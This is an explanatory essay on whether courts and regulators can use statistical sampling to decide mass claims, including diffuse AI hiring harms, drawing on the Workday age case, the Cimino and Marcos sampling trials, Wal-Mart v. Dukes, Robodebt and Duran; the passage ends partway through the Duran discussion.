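# Can courts and regulators use sampling to judge AI harms spread across millions of people?

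## What diffuse AI harm is, and how courts handle many claims at once

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people, in such small or hard-to-trace amounts, that few victims could sue alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) can easily cause it because one piece of software may make the same sort of decision about millions of people. Courts mostly decide one case at a time. Since the late 1980s, American judges and legal scholars have argued over a shortcut called sampled adjudication, in which a court examines some of the claims and applies the results to the rest. Applying the results to people nobody examined is called extrapolation. Most of the law described here is American because most of the debate has taken place in the United States.

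A hiring case now before a federal court in California shows how large such claims can be. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for over 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a human-resources software firm, and that all of them rejected him. He blames Workday's AI features, which he says mark applicants down by race, age and disability. One feature compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In 2025 Mobley asked to notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that applicants had received 1.1 billion rejections through its platform in the period at issue, and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge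 Rita Lin replied that this rough figure did not account for the limits in the group's definition, which covers only people whom the AI had scored or screened and had not recommended. She added that an accusation of widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice.

More than 15,000 people had joined the case against Workday by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes, which Workday says would include millions of people. Workday disputes the whole theory, saying that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. The court has not yet decided who is right.

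### Claims too small to bring, and too many to hear

Suppose one of those applicants, in an example with invented figures, has her chance of a certain job cut from 5 percent to 4 by a skewed score, and the job would have been worth $20,000 more to her than whatever she did instead. On average the skew cost her $200. To prove it, she needs discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records, and an expert who can work out from those records how the software treats age. If the two together cost $200,000, she will not sue, and no lawyer working for a share of the winnings will take her case. Lawyers call this a negative-value claim because it costs more to prove than it can pay, however sound it is. Some statutes, including those on job discrimination, make a losing defendant pay the winner's lawyers. That helps, but the lawyer still has to cover the costs for years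 and gets nothing if the case fails.

Most of that $200,000 is a fixed cost, because someone has to examine the software only once, however many people sue. Split among 15,000 people, the $200,000 comes to about $13 each, which makes a $200 claim worth bringing.

The applicant would also have to suspect that something was wrong, and a rejection email gives her little evidence of that. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This may be a reason to doubt the claim, as the company argues, but a small effect would look roughly the same to a single applicant, who cannot tell a 4 percent chance from a 5 percent chance. Records do not always help either. By Workday's account, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age at all, more than three years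 into the case, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not contain it.

Few people will therefore sue alone, but trying every claim individually would take too long. In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc*, Parker (1990), a federal trial judge in Texas, had thousands of asbestos claims before him, and 448 members of the group had already died waiting. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, by the law professor Abramowicz, quotes his calculation. If the court could close thirty cases a month, the trials would take six and a half years, and new claims were arriving so fast that over 5,000 untouched cases would remain at the end. At that pace of 360 cases a year, hearing everyone who has joined the Workday age claim would take almost 42 years, and hearing a million people would take nearly 2,800.

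### What each claim has to prove

A plaintiff seeking compensation usually has to show that the defendant did something wrong (fault), that the wrong caused the harm (causation), and how much the harm cost (loss). The details vary with the law. Mobley claims disparate impact, so he doesn't have to show that Workday meant to discriminate. He has to identify a particular practice, show that a protected group fared significantly worse, and show that the practice caused the gap.

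Causation divides further into general and specific causation, and much of the trouble with group claims starts with this distinction. General causation is proof that something can cause a kind of harm, or did so in a group. Specific causation is proof that it caused a particular person's harm. Medical studies can settle whether asbestos causes lung cancer, but deciding whether it caused the cancer of a man who also smoked for thirty years requires evidence about him. In the hiring case, a comparison of scores across many applicants might show that the software marks older people down. Whether a woman missed out on a job because of her lower score depends on her qualifications, the other candidates and whether the recruiter looked at the score.

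Sometimes general causation can be proved but specific causation cannot, even in principle. If an even-handed tool would have given 1,000 older applicants 40 interviews and the real tool gave them 30, ten people lost an interview, but no record shows which ten. This is a probabilistic wrong, which a statistician can show in a group but nobody can trace to particular members.

Courts have been more willing to decide fault for a whole group than to decide causation or damages that way. Crowell's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Mass Trial Plan*, a law firm's commentary from the 1990s, noted that some courts had tried key liability issues in common, with varying success, but that few would do the same for specific causation and damages. Lin's order in the Workday case outlines a similar possible split. The group could first try liability together with its request for an injunction (a court order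 to stop the practice), then try damages one person at a time. An applicant can ask for the injunction without showing that she would have got the job, because the injury there is having to compete on unequal terms, but her qualifications may matter if she seeks damages.

### Ways of bringing claims together

The best-known way to handle many claims at once is the class action, a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone similarly affected. The other members don't have to do anything. In a class action for money they can normally opt out, and the result binds those who stay in, win or lose. Because it binds people who never came to court, a judge must first approve the class action, which is called certification. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the claims must share questions of law or fact, and in the usual class action for money those shared questions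 must "predominate over any questions affecting only individual members". In effect, the judge decides whether a trial would mostly concern one thing the defendant did to everybody, in which case the class can go ahead, or each member's separate circumstances, in which case it cannot. Legal scholars use the term heterogeneity for how much claims differ in facts, fault or loss, and AI can increase or reduce it.

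Mobley's age claim uses a relative of the class action, the collective action, which covers only people who sign up. The judge checks loosely at first whether their situations are similar, and strictly once the evidence is in. On November 10, 2026 Workday therefore filed two papers, one opposing the proposed classes on race, sex, age and disability and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both on March 9, 2027. Should she break up the collective, each of its members would have to proceed individually, which for many of them puts the $200 claim back where it started. (The European Union has its own arrangement, in which organizations that a member state has approved may sue for consumers, including over breaches of the EU's AI Act.)

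When claims differ too much for a class action, American federal courts often use multidistrict litigation (MDL), which sends similar federal lawsuits to one judge for the stages before trial. Each claimant keeps a separate suit, but the defendant hands over its records only once, and one judge rules on disputes about experts. To help the parties settle, the judge may hold a bellwether trial, a trial of one case from the group held to show what the others may be worth. The result does not bind the other cases. Cases still unresolved after the pretrial stages go back to the courts they came from.

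### How a sample works

A judge in a bellwether trial, an expert witness and a regulator all look at a few cases to learn about many. How well this works depends on how those cases are chosen.

Suppose a hiring tool has scored a million applications, some of them wrongly low, and an auditor has the staff to check 400. In a random sample, every application has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can calculate how far chance is likely to throw off the estimate. The reviewers find 40 bad scores, or 10 percent. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The margin of error is the range around an estimate that reflects this chance variation. Here it is about three percentage points either way, meaning that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within three points of the truth. So the auditor can put the prevalence of bad scores, meaning the share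 of decisions in which they occur, between 7 and 13 percent, or 70,000 to 130,000 applications. A relative margin expresses the margin of error as a share of the estimate, here about 30 percent.

A confidence level means little without the interval it applies to. Abramowicz faults Parker for saying his asbestos samples had reached a "99% confidence level" without stating that interval.

The total number of applications matters much less than people expect, and a sample of 400 would work about as well for a hundred million as for one million. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Rare faults need even larger samples. If only one score in a thousand is bad, a sample of 400 will more often than not contain no bad scores, and the auditor would need about 43,000 scores to reach the same 30 percent relative margin.

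All of this assumes the sample was chosen fairly. Bias is error that comes from how the sample was chosen, and checking more cases chosen the same way does not remove it. If the auditor takes the 400 from applicants who wrote in to complain, and half of those have bad scores, the estimate is 50 percent with a margin of about five points, but it is off by 40 points. Checking 40,000 complaints would only narrow the margin around the same wrong number. Bias can also enter a sample that began as random. Abramowicz gives the example of a court officer valuing a random sample of claims by victims of the Marcos regime in the Philippines, who replaced any claimant he could not reach with another one. In effect, he was using the claims of people able to cooperate to estimate the value of everyone else's.

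### Four uses for a sample

A court can try a sample of the claims in full, then give everyone else a judgment for the average award without a hearing. Parker planned to do this for the asbestos claims.

A party can also use a sample to prove a common fact. For example, an expert might run several thousand stored applications through the hiring tool and testify about how it treats age. This is representative proof, which uses evidence about some members of a group, or about a shared practice, to prove a fact about all of them. The finding also applies to people outside the sample, but only on that question, and they may still have to prove their own causation and loss. Abramowicz considers sampling within a single case a much smaller departure from existing practice than sampling the cases themselves.

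Bellwether trials use a sample of cases to help set settlement amounts. Lawyers for both sides study a handful of verdicts and negotiate over the remaining claims, and any claimant can refuse the amount offered.

Finally, a regulator or a company can sample records to find a violation rate, which is how often a system breaks a rule. An incident audit is a systematic check of this kind that uses an AI system's records to find how often the system does harm, and to whom. It needs no claimants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people's use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remain limited. Incident records can show that a harm happens, but measuring how often it happens requires counting cases against a known total.

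One estimate can be ample for one of these purposes and far too weak for another. A prevalence of 7 to 13 percent is plenty for a regulator deciding whether to investigate. As a reason to pay each of a million applicants a tenth of a full award it is much more contentious, since about nine in ten of them had a correct score. Five positions have grown up around the question of which uses the law should allow:

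- Extend sampled verdicts: courts should try a random sample of claims and apply the average to the rest, because for most victims the real alternative is no hearing at all.
- Require individual proof: a court should order payment only on evidence about the particular person who is to receive it.
- Use samples as evidence about a shared system: where everyone faced the same software, a sample may prove what the software did, and individual questions can wait.
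- Run test trials that guide settlement: a few real verdicts should inform the bargaining, and every claimant should stay free to refuse the result.
- Leave the work to public bodies: regulators and compensation schemes should measure the harm, penalize it and pay for it without trying claims one by one.

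## The case for trying a sample and extending the result

Supporters of extending sampled verdicts argue that an average award, though it looks crude next to an individual trial, is better than no award, which is what most claimants in a mass case can otherwise expect.

Saks and Blanck (1992), in *Justice Improved*, made the first sustained academic case for trying a sample and extending the result, with asbestos litigation in mind. In 1990 plaintiffs were filing 1,140 asbestos cases a month in the federal courts, two for every one that closed. Cases that closed in the early 1980s had cost defendants an average of about $101,000 each, of which the injured person kept $39,000 and the rest went to litigation. Saks and Blanck argued that a well-run sample can even produce more precise and reliable results than case-by-case trials, and that critics are wrong to treat the individual trial as the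 measure of fairness.

Bone's *Statistical Adjudication* (1993) was more cautious. Claimants in a sampled case get averages instead of awards fitted to their own facts, and only those in the sample get a day in court. Bone disagreed with Saks and Blanck, concluding that sampling sacrifices significant accuracy. He still found it justifiable in some situations, because a court that cannot give everyone a trial has to ration trials somehow. According to Abramowicz's summary of the later literature, Laurens Walker and John Monahan offered a variation on the Saks and Blanck plan in 1998, and Alexandra Lahav argued in 2012 that averaging promotes equality.

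The largest plan of this kind concerned "light" cigarettes. Monahan and Walker, in later work, describe how Judge Jack Weinstein of New York certified a nationwide class of an estimated 50 million smokers and planned to replace all individual hearings with findings from statistical samples. An appeals court reversed the certification in 2008, before any such trial took place. Two other judges used sampling in cases that reached judgment, one for asbestos workers in Texas and one for victims of the Marcos regime in the Philippines.

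### Cimino: 160 verdicts for 2,298 people

Parker, the Texas judge with the asbestos backlog, tried this twice. Under his first plan, a jury would hear the full cases of 11 representative plaintiffs and any evidence the two sides offered about 30 others, 15 picked by each side. Experts would testify about how the remaining 2,990 people compared with these 41. The jury would set one lump sum for each disease, and the judge would divide the money afterwards. The 41 were not a random sample, so nobody could have calculated a margin of error for the result.

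The defendants asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Parker's, to stop the plan before trial, and in January 1990 it did. Higginbotham (1990), in *In Re Fibreboard Corporation*, held that the lump-sum stage would change Texas law, which a federal court hearing Texas claims has to follow. Texas requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant's product caused the illness and what the illness cost, and Higginbotham wrote that these elements "focus upon individuals, not groups." Expert comparisons could establish only general causation. The plaintiffs conceded that some people would get more or less than at a trial of their own. Higginbotham found the practical arguments for the plan compelling but thought it was up to Congress and the state legislature to act on them. He did not block the trial of common issues, and he encouraged Parker to keep experimenting.

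Parker's second plan replaced the hand-picked 41 with a random sample. A first jury spent about eight weeks on the common questions and found the insulation products defective because they lacked an adequate warning. It also decided the cases of ten class representatives in full, and nine of them won. The jury was then supposed to decide which trades at which worksites had enough exposure to each company's products. The parties instead agreed to assign each remaining company 10 percent of the responsibility, while the defendants kept their right to challenge the whole approach on appeal. Meanwhile, two new juries heard 160 randomly chosen cases, deciding only whether each person had an asbestos-related disease and the amount of damages. Twelve of the 160 got nothing, and Parker reduced the awards of 35 others. Everyone outside the sample was to receive the sample's average award for their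 disease.

| Disease | People in the class | Sampled | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

Applying these averages to everyone outside the sample gives a total of roughly $1.2 billion, before any division of responsibility among the companies. Each asbestosis verdict stood for 21 people, so if one jury had awarded $1 million too much, it would have added $20,000 to the award of each of the thousand or so asbestosis claimants outside the sample. Pleural disease, a scarring of the lining of the lungs, is usually much less serious than lung cancer, yet its average award was slightly higher. With 25 lung cancer verdicts, it is hard to tell whether that reflects the ages or smoking habits of the lung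 cancer victims, or only the luck of which cases came up and which jury heard them.

After the verdicts, Parker held a one-day hearing on whether the sample was representative. The expert he relied on had compared the sampled people with the rest on twelve characteristics, such as age, smoking, trade and years of exposure, and found that the mix matched. Parker's 99 percent figure came from this comparison, so it described the mix of people, not how close the average award was to the right one. In the 1998 *Cimino* appeal, Garwood pointed out that none of the experts had claimed that the damages in the sample represented the damages outside it, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers' office had supplied the data. The defendants had depositions in all the cases and medical examinations of about 1,400 class members, but offered no evidence that the sample was skewed.

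In defending the plan, Parker wrote that the defendants were complaining about a 1 percent chance that the result would differ significantly from that of individual trials, while the plaintiffs were certain to be shut out of court without some such plan. The plaintiffs had agreed to accept average awards, and he saw no way for the defendants to show that individual trials would have cost them less.

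The Fifth Circuit reversed in August 1998, nearly eight years after the last sampled verdict. It threw out all 143 judgments from the sample and the five extended ones, one for each disease. Garwood held that the extended judgments violated Texas law and the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial, because no jury had heard any evidence about those five people. The sampled judgments failed because the juries had been told to assume that every claimant had had enough exposure to asbestos, so no jury had decided whether the product of Pittsburgh Corning, the main company still in the case, had made any of those people ill. Parker had written that the effort would not have been worth it if it closed only 169 cases (the 160 in the sample and the nine winning representatives). The only judgments against Pittsburgh Corning to survive were those of the nine representatives, who had had complete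 trials.

*Complex Litigation* (1998), a commentary from the University of Texas law school, warned that the ruling might derail other plans to sample damages. A better plan could have avoided part of the problem by letting the two juries that heard the 160 cases also decide causation. But any extension of verdicts would still fail under the same law, because the people outside the sample have not had a jury.

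### Hilao: 137 claims for 9,541 people

A jury in Hawaii found in 1992 that Ferdinand Marcos's estate was liable for torture, summary executions and disappearances committed by the Philippine military and paramilitary forces between 1972 and 1986. It later added $1.2 billion in exemplary damages, which are meant to deter others. Compensation still had to be decided for the victims and their families, who had sent in 10,059 claim forms. The court rejected 518 on their face, and a computer drew 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random: 67 for torture, 52 for execution and 18 for disappearance.

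The trial judge appointed a special master, an outside lawyer who takes evidence for a court, to oversee sworn interviews of the 137 claimants and their witnesses in the Philippines. The estate had notice but sent nobody. According to *In Re Estate of Marcos Human Rights Litigation* (Real, 1995), the master ranked each torture claim from 1 to 5 by severity and capped lost earnings at $120,000 a person. He recommended rejecting six of the 137 claims. The valid claims averaged $51,719 for torture, $128,515 for execution and $107,853 for disappearance.

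He then cut the number of remaining claims by 5 percent, to allow for invalid ones, and multiplied the result by the averages, which gave about $767 million. The jury could accept, change or reject his figures. It deliberated for five days, threw out only two of the sampled claims, departed from his recommendations in 46 instances, and adopted his awards for everyone outside the sample. The total was just over $766 million.

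The court never identified which of the 9,404 remaining claims were the invalid 5 percent. The master reduced the total to allow for them, and all the remaining claimants could share in it. If his rate was right, the estate paid what it owed, but people with valid claims received less because they shared the money with those whose claims were invalid.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the award in 1996 by two votes to one. In *Hilao v. Estate Of Marcos*, Fletcher (1996) weighed the estate's interests against the claimants'. She reasoned that the estate had an interest only in the total it had to pay, and that sampling somewhat increased the risk of error in that total, whereas the claimants had no practical chance of 9,541 separate hearings. The ruling is narrower than it looks, because the estate had challenged only the trial court's method of estimating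 how many claims were valid, and it objected to the dollar averages too late for the appeals court to consider. The court was also not bound by a state's law on what each plaintiff must prove, and Garwood later distinguished the case from Cimino on that ground.

Judge Pamela Rymer dissented because she could not accept that reviewing interview transcripts from a sample of victims could settle who had harmed the others and how much they were owed. She also noted that the plaintiffs' statistician would normally have wanted 384 claims, enough for a margin of five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, but settled for 136 because he expected most claims to be valid. The standard formula gives 136 if one assumes that nine claims in ten are valid, and since the master rejected only six, the assumption held up well enough. But the calculation covered only the share of valid claims, not the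 dollar averages. The average for disappearances came from 17 people and set the awards for 880.

Her other point, about substitutions in the sample, is more serious. The statistician had drawn three lists. When the plaintiffs' lawyers could not reach someone on the first, they took the person with the same number on the next. Of the 137 people who testified, 124 came from the first list, 11 from the second and 2 from the third. So at least 13 of the people the computer first selected were missing from the sample. If all their claims had been invalid, the share of invalid claims would have been about 14 percent instead of 4, and the estate's bill would have been about a tenth too high. The bias could also run the other way, since the people hardest to find may include those whom the regime hurt most, but nobody checked.

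### When an average beats a trial

Saks and Blanck thought sampling could be more accurate than individual trials, while Bone thought it was usually less accurate. Edward Cheng's essay *When 10 Trials are Better than 1000* questions the common assumption that sampling is only "second best". Whether sampling is more accurate in a given case depends largely on two quantities.

Suppose every claim has a true value, the award an ideal court would reach. If many juries heard the same claim, their verdicts would scatter around that value. J is the standard deviation of those verdicts, roughly their typical distance from the true value. True values also differ from one claimant to the next, and C, their standard deviation, measures this heterogeneity.

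An individual trial misses the true value by about J. Now suppose the court tries a random sample of n claims and gives everyone else the average. For a person outside the sample, the award is wrong for two reasons. Her claim differs from the typical claim, which contributes C². The sample average also misses the true average, because each verdict in it varies with both C and J, and averaging n verdicts divides that variance by n. Independent errors add up as squares, so her award misses by about

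√(C² + (C² + J²)/n)

If J = $60,000, C = $40,000 and the sample size is 100, the average misses by about $40,600, while a trial of her own would miss by $60,000. If C is $80,000 instead, the average misses by about $80,600, and she would do better with the trial. As a rule of thumb, averaging is more accurate when claims differ from one another by less than juries differ about the same claim.

Trying more cases hardly changes this. With C at $40,000, ten thousand sampled verdicts would still leave an error of about $40,000, because the average leaves out what is particular to her. Sorting claims into more uniform groups helps because it lowers C, which is why Parker grouped claims by five diseases and the Marcos court by three kinds of abuse. The groups can be fairly small, since with only 15 sampled verdicts, the number Parker had for mesothelioma, the error in the first example rises only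 to about $44,100.

Courts usually don't know C or J, however. The spread of the sampled verdicts combines the two, and to separate them a court would have to put the same claims before several juries. The Marcos case hints at how often decision-makers disagree, since the jury departed from the special master in 46 instances on the same evidence. But the jurors had his report, so two independent decision-makers would probably have disagreed more often. The formula also leaves out any error that all juries share. If juries in one county give asbestos victims twice what they should, sampling will reproduce that mistake, and so will individual trials.

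The numbers can be quite different for diffuse AI harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring tool wrongly marks down one applicant in ten, that each of these loses $2,000, and that the others lose nothing. The average loss is $200, and C is $600. Paying everybody $200 misses the true loss by $600 on the same measure, and paying nobody anything misses it by about $632. The average award therefore matches money to victims only slightly better than no award, but it raises the company's bill from nothing to the full amount of the harm. Some scholars would instead pay each person in proportion to the probability that the defendant harmed her, though that raises other questions.

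### Paying the right total

A company deciding how much to spend on preventing harm compares that cost with what it expects to pay if the harm occurs. Which victims receive the money matters little to that decision. If few people can afford to sue, the company expects to pay almost nothing and has little reason to take care. Trying a sample of cases and extending the result to everyone can raise the expected payment to match the harm, and supporters think this is enough to justify the method even where individual awards are imprecise.

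This argument can hold where the accuracy argument fails. In the example with 100 sampled verdicts, the company's total, divided by the number of claims, is off by about $7,200 when C is $40,000 and by about $10,000 when C is $80,000. Doubling the differences among claimants made averaging bad for a typical claimant instead of good, but it made the company's total only a little less certain.

Bone discusses a case in which only the total mattered. The United States sought repayment from one insurer for as many as four million Medicare payments, worth perhaps $223 million. With one plaintiff and one defendant, sampling could not overpay or underpay any individual. Bone thought sampling in such a case can give a more accurate total than reviewing every claim. The special master, however, insisted on reviewing every claim.

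A promise of average awards also affects who comes forward. People have more reason to file weak claims if nobody will examine them, and people with strong claims have a reason to leave and sue alone. The Marcos court dealt with the first problem by making claimants sign their forms under penalty of perjury. Real noted that the same jury awarded significantly more per person to plaintiffs who had opted out than to class members. He took this to mean that individual trials would have cost the estate more. But the plaintiffs who opted out may have had worse injuries or better evidence, in which case we can infer little about the 9,541 from the comparison.

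### Equal awards, or equal chances

Lahav's argument is about treating claimants equally. Two people with identical injuries who go before separate juries will usually get different amounts. If J is $60,000, their verdicts will typically differ by about $85,000, and nothing about either person explains the difference. Under averaging, they receive the same amount. In Abramowicz's summary, Lahav argued that the Supreme Court had stressed liberty in class action cases and that statistical adjudication would serve equality of outcome. She was defending an approach the Court had dismissed the year before, in a case against Wal-Mart, as "Trial by Formula".

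But averaging also gives the same amount to people whose injuries differ. Whether it makes awards more equal in the sense that matters again depends on whether C is smaller than J, so the equality argument is strong in about the same cases as the accuracy argument.

David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell proposed a more drastic approach in 2005. As Abramowicz describes it, a court would flip a coin for every lawsuit. Half would end at once with nothing for the plaintiff. The other half would go ahead, and a plaintiff who won would collect double. The defendant's expected damages would stay the same, with half as many cases to litigate. The proposal covers all lawsuits, not only mass ones, and Rosenberg and Shavell expected that many parties would settle before filing. Unlike averaging, however, the coin flip can give identical claimants different awards, even though their chances are equal. Someone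 with a sound $200 claim would receive either $400 or nothing, which is $200 too much or too little.

Doubling damages would also do little for diffuse harm, because a $400 claim is no more worth bringing than a $200 one when proof costs $200,000. Letting through one case in a thousand and multiplying its damages by a thousand would change that. Rosenberg and Shavell rejected even modest steps in this direction, such as one case in ten at tenfold damages, because of the risk to both sides. Abramowicz suspects they knew their proposal could only be a thought experiment for now. He suggests that victims agree to pool their claims, so that those whose cases are not selected still share in the winnings.

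### A statute that allows it

Higginbotham had said that arguments for sampling belonged before a legislature, and in 1992 Ontario's legislature accepted some of them. Under section 23 of the province's Class Proceedings Act, a judge deciding the amount or distribution of an award may admit statistical information that the ordinary rules of evidence would exclude, including information from sampling. The information must have been compiled using principles generally accepted by experts in statistics. Section 24 allows the judge to set a defendant's total liability without proof from individual class members, when the only remaining question is the amount of money and the total can reasonably be worked out that way. The judge may then order that members share the total on an average or proportional basis, after considering whether working out exact shares would be impractical.

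So a judge in Ontario is expressly allowed to do something like the last step in the Marcos case. The sections would not have helped Parker, because section 24 applies only once everything except the money has been settled, and nobody had decided whose asbestos made each plaintiff ill. Ontario's Court of Appeal has also read the section strictly, refusing in a 2012 overtime case against the Bank of Nova Scotia to let a random sample of employees establish the total, because evidence from the sampled employees would itself be proof by individual members.

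## The case for individual proof and against averaging

Opponents of averaging think a court should order payment to a person only on evidence about that person. Ontario's legislature has allowed judges to sometimes award class members an average amount. The US Congress has given federal courts no similar general power, although a committee of federal judges asked it in 1991 to authorize sampling in asbestos cases.

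Supporters of individual proof argue that when a court orders an employer to pay a worker, it decides that the employer wronged that worker. If nobody has looked at her case, the court may know only that the employer wronged six workers in ten. The law also lets some facts defeat a claim, and most of these concern one person. For example, the employer may have passed her over because she lacked a required qualification. Under sampling, the employer can prove such facts against the workers in the sample. For everyone else, it gets a discount on the total, and some of the money still goes to workers whose claims it could have defeated.

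The worker can lose too. Even if she has the best evidence in the class, the court will never see it, and the judgment will usually stop her from suing again.

Someone can favor individual proof and still accept that an average is sometimes closer to the true value than a jury's verdict. But even a mistaken verdict includes a finding about the plaintiff, which she or the employer can challenge, whereas an average award includes no finding about her.

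### One paragraph in Wal-Mart v. Dukes

The US Supreme Court took this side in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the text of which is published by Justia. Three women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women who had worked at Wal-Mart's 3,400 American stores since December 1998. They said the company let local managers set pay and promotions largely as they liked, and that the managers favored men. They wanted an injunction and back pay for wages lost to discrimination.

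To make the back-pay claims manageable, the Ninth Circuit suggested using the method from its Marcos case. A special master would examine a random sample of the women's claims, and the court would apply the results to the rest. Wal-Mart could defend itself in the sampled cases, which the Ninth Circuit thought would show roughly what share of the women were paid less for reasons other than discrimination.

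Justice Antonin Scalia called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it, relying on two statutes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a court cannot order back pay for a worker if the employer shows that it acted for any reason other than discrimination. Under the Rules Enabling Act, the Supreme Court's procedural rules for federal courts, including the class action rule, Rule 23, may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right." Scalia reasoned that a judge therefore cannot certify a class on the assumption that Wal-Mart will be unable to raise its defenses to individual claims.

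Individual proof, as Scalia described it, lets each worker rely on what the class has already proved. Once a class proves a general pattern of discrimination, the court presumes that each member was a victim, and the employer has to show a lawful reason for how it treated her. The Ninth Circuit's plan would have removed this last step for everyone outside the sample.

The justices split five to four on a separate question, whether the class had anything in common to try. The majority thought not, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions, but it added that a biased test used on every applicant would be a different matter. Nobody dissented on sampling, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and the three justices who joined her partial dissent signed the part of the opinion containing that paragraph. They may not have given it much thought, since all nine agreed that the plaintiffs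 had used the wrong kind of class action for individual back pay, which was enough to decide that issue.

The ruling also protected some of the women. Members of this kind of class have no right to opt out. The women's lawyers had left out claims for compensatory damages, which made it easier to present the case as mainly about an injunction. Scalia pointed out that a woman who lost on back pay might then be unable to sue for those damages.

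### Due process as the underlying worry

The Supreme Court's paragraph on sampling in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* doesn't explain why sampling changes a substantive right. Abramowicz points out that many procedural and evidentiary rulings shift results at the margins, and nobody thinks they violate the Rules Enabling Act. He also notes that the Act only preserves rights that already exist. If Wal-Mart had a right to contest each claim, that right must have come from another source.

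Abramowicz thinks the limit on sampling comes from due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which at a minimum gives a party the opportunity to be heard. On this reading, a court may use statistical evidence but may not decide a claim while refusing to hear evidence about it. The usual due process test weighs each side's interests against the burden of more procedure, and the Marcos court used it to approve sampling. Abramowicz suggests that the Supreme Court could accept that test and still hold that due process always requires some hearing.

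Abramowicz admits that this is speculative, since neither Dukes nor the Court's later sampling case, Tyson Foods, contains a due process holding. Other scholars, including Bone and Jonah Gelbach, read the two cases as leaving considerable room for sampling where claims are alike. The reason for the Court's objection matters because a better sample or a more uniform class might satisfy a concern about accuracy, but no improvement in the statistics would address a concern about people going unheard. Abramowicz's best evidence is that no justice wrote in defense of sampling, despite twenty years of articles and a brief from statisticians. He still thinks the Court might uphold a sampling scheme enacted by Congress, particularly one run by an agency.

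### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a class has 1,000 women. Discrimination cost 300 of them $10,000 each and another 300 of them $2,000 each. The other 400 lost nothing, because they would have been paid the same without it. A perfect sample would show that 60 percent of claims are valid and that the average valid claim is worth $6,000. That gives a total of $3.6 million, exactly what the company owes. If the court splits it equally, every woman gets $3,600.

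| Her real loss | Women | Average award | Gain or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 300 | $3,600 | $6,400 too little |
| $2,000 | 300 | $3,600 | $1,600 too much |
| Nothing | 400 | $3,600 | $3,600 too much |

The women who lost most recover 36 percent of their losses, and 40 percent of the money goes to women who lost nothing. A larger sample would not help. Sorting the women into groups would help only if the court could tell which women had lost money, and how much.

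### Robodebt

A government can do a lot of damage by mistaking an average for a fact about a person, as Australia did between 2015 and 2019. Its automated Robodebt system, which used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, looked for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. The benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly figure. The system divided that figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

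Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had none. Suppose also, to keep the numbers simple, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She was entitled to $500 each time, but her averaged income would entitle her to only $50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

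This calculation uses the correct yearly income but moves earnings from months when she was working into months when she was not. For people who had reported honestly, such errors could create false debts but could not cancel real ones, so they did not balance out across the population. This makes Robodebt worse than a sampled verdict, which can at least get the total right. Robodebt also made recipients responsible for correcting the errors, which could mean finding payslips several years old.

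In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid because averaged income could not establish that she owed it. Justice Bernard Murphy, approving an initial class action settlement in 2021, put the scheme's unlawful debts at $1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people, of whom some 381,000 had paid around $751 million. A Royal Commission later found that the scheme had traumatized people "on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

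The first settlement, reached in 2020, was worth more than $1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. It included only about $112 million in compensation, which the government distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That settlement preceded the Royal Commission's findings, and the claimants' law firm appealed in 2024. The government agreed to pay another $475 million, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of $3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government over $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

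### Duran: a sample of 21

Averaging can also get the total wrong if the sample is bad. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2014), the California Supreme Court reviewed the trial of an unpaid overtime claim by 260 bank employees who sold loans to small businesses. California employers don't have to pay overtime to salespeople who spend more than half their working time selling away from the office. The bank treated all 260 as exempt under that rule, but they said they worked mostly in the office.

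The bank wanted special masters to hold individual hearings. The employees' statistician wanted to survey the whole class first and design a sample from the results. The trial judge instead had a clerk draw 20 names and added the two named plaintiffs, and 21 of these people testified during a trial that took 40 court days. He found that the bank had misclassified all 21, and therefore the whole class of 260. The 21 averaged 11.86 hours of overtime a week, and he applied this figure to everyone. With interest, the award came to about $15 million, or more than $57,000 a person.

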